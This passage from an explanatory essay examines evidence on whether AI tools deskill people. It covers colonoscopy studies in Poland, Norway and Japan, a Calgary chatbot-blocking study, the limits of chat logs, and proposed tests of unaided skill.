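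Even so, the ALEKS records are worth checking for differences between kinds of user. If one student in nine accounted for the whole fall from 80 to 75 percent on supervised word problems, those students' scores would have dropped to about 35 percent while everyone else's stayed the same.

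## Whether experienced professionals lose skills

Most of the students and developers in the experiments so far were still learning. Deskilling is the loss of a skill someone once had, so to find it, researchers have to study people who were already good at something before they started using AI. The best-known such study is about doctors who look for growths in the bowel.

### Colonoscopies in four Polish centres

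In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel and watches the video for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared how often doctors at four Polish centres found adenomas before and after the centres introduced an AI detection tool in late 2021. The tool highlights suspicious areas on the live video but, unlike generative AI, can't answer questions or write text.

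Once the centres had the tool, they used it on some days and not on others. The researchers mainly compared examinations done without AI in roughly the three months before the tool arrived with those done without it in the three months after. They left out each centre's first 100 examinations after the tool arrived, when doctors were still getting used to it. All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 27.6 years of experience.

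| Examinations | Number | Found at least one adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before the tool arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, tool off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, tool on | 734 | 25.3% |

The adenoma detection rate without AI fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 0.69 times the earlier odds (0.53 to 0.89).

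The drop was much larger among the five female doctors, whose detection rate fell from 37.5 to 22.4 percent, than among the 14 male doctors, whose rate fell from 25.2 to 22.4 percent. If both groups had kept their earlier rates, they would have found adenomas in about 40 more patients, and the five women account for two thirds of that shortfall. Something particular to those five doctors or their patients could therefore explain much of the result. Rates also fell most at the centres where they had started highest, which the researchers say could partly be regression to the mean, the tendency for unusually high results to be followed by more typical ones. That is a poor explanation for the overall drop, because the rate fell at all four centres.

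### Workload, patients and a missing comparison

The researchers didn't randomise which examinations came before the tool and which came after, so anything else that changed that winter could have caused the drop. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, pointed to workload. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, which could have left doctors tired or hurried.

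Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge this, explaining that Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from the waiting list. But the study counted only diagnostic examinations, so if these replaced screening ones, the doctors may not have been much busier overall. The earlier counts for the four centres are also oddly similar, at 197, 198, 199 and 201, although the paper describes them as all the eligible examinations from about three months. If the researchers actually collected about 200 per centre, the apparent doubling is weak evidence of a heavier workload.

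The suspension is a better reason to suspect that the mix of patients changed. People from the waiting list may have had less urgent symptoms and fewer adenomas to find. The later patients were slightly younger, which should lower the detection rate, and more of them were men, which should raise it. Adjusting for age group and sex barely changed the estimate, but the researchers didn't know why 37 percent of the patients had come for the examination. They also had no record of how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, so they couldn't check whether anyone had rushed.

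In examinations with AI, the adenoma detection rate was lower than before the tool arrived, though not significantly. This could mean either that the later patients had fewer adenomas or that the doctors had got worse and the tool made up only part of the loss. Adding a Polish centre that never bought the tool would have helped most. If its rate had also fallen after January, AI would be an unlikely cause.

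The number of adenomas found per examination fell from 0.54 to 0.43, or 20 percent, almost the same proportion as the main measure, but it is a noisier measure and the fall was not statistically significant (p = 0.071). Margondai and colleagues find the lack of a significant fall in secondary measures like this one hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. The size of the fall weakens this common objection. The number of advanced adenomas, which are more dangerous, stayed at about 0.06 per examination. That is more reassuring, although they are so rare that the study could have missed a fall of nearly half.

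### A lost skill or a changed habit?

Osmani also doubted that someone with 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggested that the doctors had changed their habits instead. Budzyń and colleagues also write that such experienced doctors' skills were unlikely to change much over a short period, but they use this to argue that other causes of the drop are less likely. The same reasoning counts against rapid deskilling. In comments reported by The Hospitalist, the researchers said the drop "points to a genuine change in behavior", which describes their finding better than deskilling does.

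In an eye-tracking study by Troya and colleagues, doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance over the screen when AI was on, perhaps because they were waiting for it to highlight something. If this became a habit, doctors working without the tool would miss adenomas that they would still recognise if they looked at them. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue in a letter to the journal, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, that doctors may also spend the attention they save on other parts of the job, such as exposing the whole bowel wall. In their reply to this and other letters, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori called their study "hypothesis-generating" and asked for rigorous trials.

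A change of habit also seems the effect most likely to carry over to chatbots. If Maria is used to a chatbot checking her arrears figures, she may read them less closely when it is down. The 6-point drop itself doesn't carry over, because the bowel tool does one visual task and runs constantly, whereas Maria decides when to use a chatbot and can give it the whole analysis.

### Doctors in Norway and Japan

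In a June 2026 Norwegian study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted how often a doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
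| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's rate after AI differed significantly from its rate before. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp afterwards were 0.93 times the original odds (0.76 to 1.12). A lasting loss as large as the Polish estimate of 0.69 is therefore unlikely for them, but a fall from 28 to 23 percent is still consistent with this range.

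Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may be temporary, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days and the Norwegians had stopped. This is plausible, but so are other explanations. The experienced Norwegians found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it. The Norwegian study also excluded polyps under 5 millimetres, where a loss might be greatest. The inexperienced doctors were still learning during the study, which could have hidden a loss, and three of them did 25 or fewer examinations in the final phase.

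A Japanese study casts some doubt on the idea that doctors get worse while they are still using AI on other patients. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed one hospital for three years after it put AI in half of its examination rooms. Doctors worked in both kinds of room, much as the Polish doctors had AI on some days only. In 4,712 matched examinations, detection without AI did not decline, and doctors who had started with high rates improved. However, every doctor was exposed to AI, so three years of ordinary experience could have outweighed any harm. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls the result reassuring but notes that the team included developers of the AI system. (It also wrongly states that the Polish drop was greatest among less experienced doctors, when all 19 were highly experienced.)

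A steady detection rate may also hide a shift towards trivial growths. In *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, Henry and East (2026) point out that the Japanese doctors found significantly more invasive cancers without AI (31 versus 16, in groups of equal size) and suggest that AI distracts doctors from serious lesions. Okumura answers in *Reply to Henry and East* that AI would make little difference to finding tumours this large (2 centimetres on average), so the patients probably differed in some way the study didn't measure. If so, the matched groups were less alike than they seemed.

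There is little comparable evidence from other skilled work. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study. *Artificial Intelligence-Induced Deskilling in Interventional Pulmonology* surveyed lung specialists about how they perceive the risk, which doesn't show whether their performance has changed. Budzyń and colleagues cite research in which heavy automation worsened pilots' manual flying, but an autopilot isn't generative AI either. None of these studies tests whether an experienced lawyer, writer or programmer gets worse after a year of using a chatbot.

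### Blocking the chatbot and giving it back

Taking AI away once, as in the fourth essay session, can't distinguish a lasting loss from temporary difficulty working without a familiar tool. The University of Calgary's *How AI Chatbots Affect Cognition, Behavior, and Physiology across Access/Abstinence Phases* describes a study designed to follow participants for about two weeks as they use AI normally, then with a block they can bypass, then with a full block, and finally normally again. They answer short questions three times a day and visit the laboratory five times, including a baseline visit. At each visit they do 60 to 75 minutes of thinking tasks while sensors record brain activity, heart activity, breathing and pupil size. Recruitment has closed, but the university has posted no results.

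The same investigator, Junho Park, also leads the University of Calgary's *AI and Everyday Tasks Study*. It uses similar sensors during a single visit of up to two hours, in which participants have AI for some tasks but not others. The study can measure how people's bodies respond while they have a chatbot, but not how they respond after several days without one.

With repeated visits, different explanations predict different patterns. Suppose participants do the thinking tasks without AI each time. These scores are invented:

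| What is happening | Normal use | Block they can bypass | Full block | Normal use again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People are unsettled by losing AI | 70 | 67 | 63 | 70 |
| Unaided thinking recovers with use | 70 | 72 | 76 | 72 |
| People get better at the tests | 70 | 72 | 74 | 76 |
| AI has no effect, or a loss that two weeks can't reverse | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 |

The block that people can bypass may also help distinguish habit from need. Someone who opens a chatbot out of habit might stop when it takes an extra step, while someone who can't do the work alone will probably bypass the block.

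Real scores would be harder to interpret because several of these things can happen at once. Everyone goes through the phases in the same order, and the study's description mentions no group that keeps normal access throughout. Such a group would show how much people improve just by repeating the tests. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* makes the same criticism of the four-week study by Rani and colleagues, in which accuracy just after AI use declined. The Calgary study also doesn't require participants to be regular chatbot users, and blocking a chatbot they rarely use won't change much. Since nobody tested these people before they first used AI, flat scores couldn't show whether they had lost any skills years ago.

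### What chat logs leave out

Fan explains why AI companies' records of millions of conversations don't show whether people are gaining or losing skills. People can use AI to apply skills they already have (the "stock") or while they are still building them ("formation"). The records capture the task, the AI's output and sometimes how the person worked with the AI, but not what the person could do alone before or afterwards. Fan calls this the "stock–formation gap".

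Suppose Maria and Tom each ask a chatbot for the same help with a report, and both reports are good:

| | Report written with AI | Alone, before using AI | Alone, a year later | Change in skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maria | 90 | 85 | 75 | −10 |
| Tom | 90 | 40 | 60 | +20 |

Two people could have identical chat logs even though one has lost skill and the other has gained it. Labels for how people use AI don't show which has happened either. Anthropic classed about 47 percent of 574,740 student conversations as "direct", meaning that the student gave an instruction and took the output with little discussion. Some of those students may have known the material already, and others may have studied the answer after closing the chat.

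The records also seem to cover skilled work more than beginners' work. Across 670 American occupations, average exposure to AI was 12 to 13 percent in those that require at least a bachelor's degree and under 1 percent in those that require little preparation. Fan acknowledges that these averages don't show which users were learning something new, and claims only that the records can't show whether AI erodes skill.

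Scores achieved with AI can't replace a test without it either. In their logic-puzzle experiment, Wu and colleagues found that predictions based on people's scores with AI overestimated how well they later did alone. Fan analysed data on 181 university students who scored much higher on assignments, where they could use AI, than in supervised exams without it. But the exams also differed in format, timing and stakes, so the gap can't be attributed to AI.

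Fan proposes linking students' chats, with their consent, to tests taken without AI. Students would take a test at the start, and later tests, some immediate and some delayed, would include new kinds of problem. Fan expects effects of only 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations, so wants thousands of participants. Even a simple comparison of two equal groups would need about 3,100 people in total for an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations.

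### Testing professionals without AI

Employers could run a similar test. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) proposes testing everyone, then giving teams an AI checking tool in random order, and later testing them without it. Teams that had not yet received the tool would provide a comparison over the same months. In Poland, such a comparison would have helped to separate the effect of AI from that of the suspended screening programme. Measuring performance when the tool breaks down is a poor alternative, because whatever caused the breakdown may also make the work harder.

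Announced tests could miss the kind of lapse in habit that may explain the Polish drop, because a doctor who knows about the test will probably search the screen as carefully as they can. Planting errors in ordinary work, without saying which cases contain them, would come closer to measuring how carefully people usually check. Tests also give people practice, so frequent testing could prevent the loss that researchers are trying to measure. That practice is good for an employer, and van de Sande and colleagues recommend regular work with the AI off for this reason.

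Some lost skills aren't worth testing for. In Tanner (2026), *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, the surgeon Nabil Chehade recalls worrying that younger colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery wouldn't know how to open the abdomen when something went wrong. He says that 15 to 20 years later, surgeons can deal with many of those complications without opening it. Doctors still need to be able to find adenomas unaided, however, because the tool misses some.
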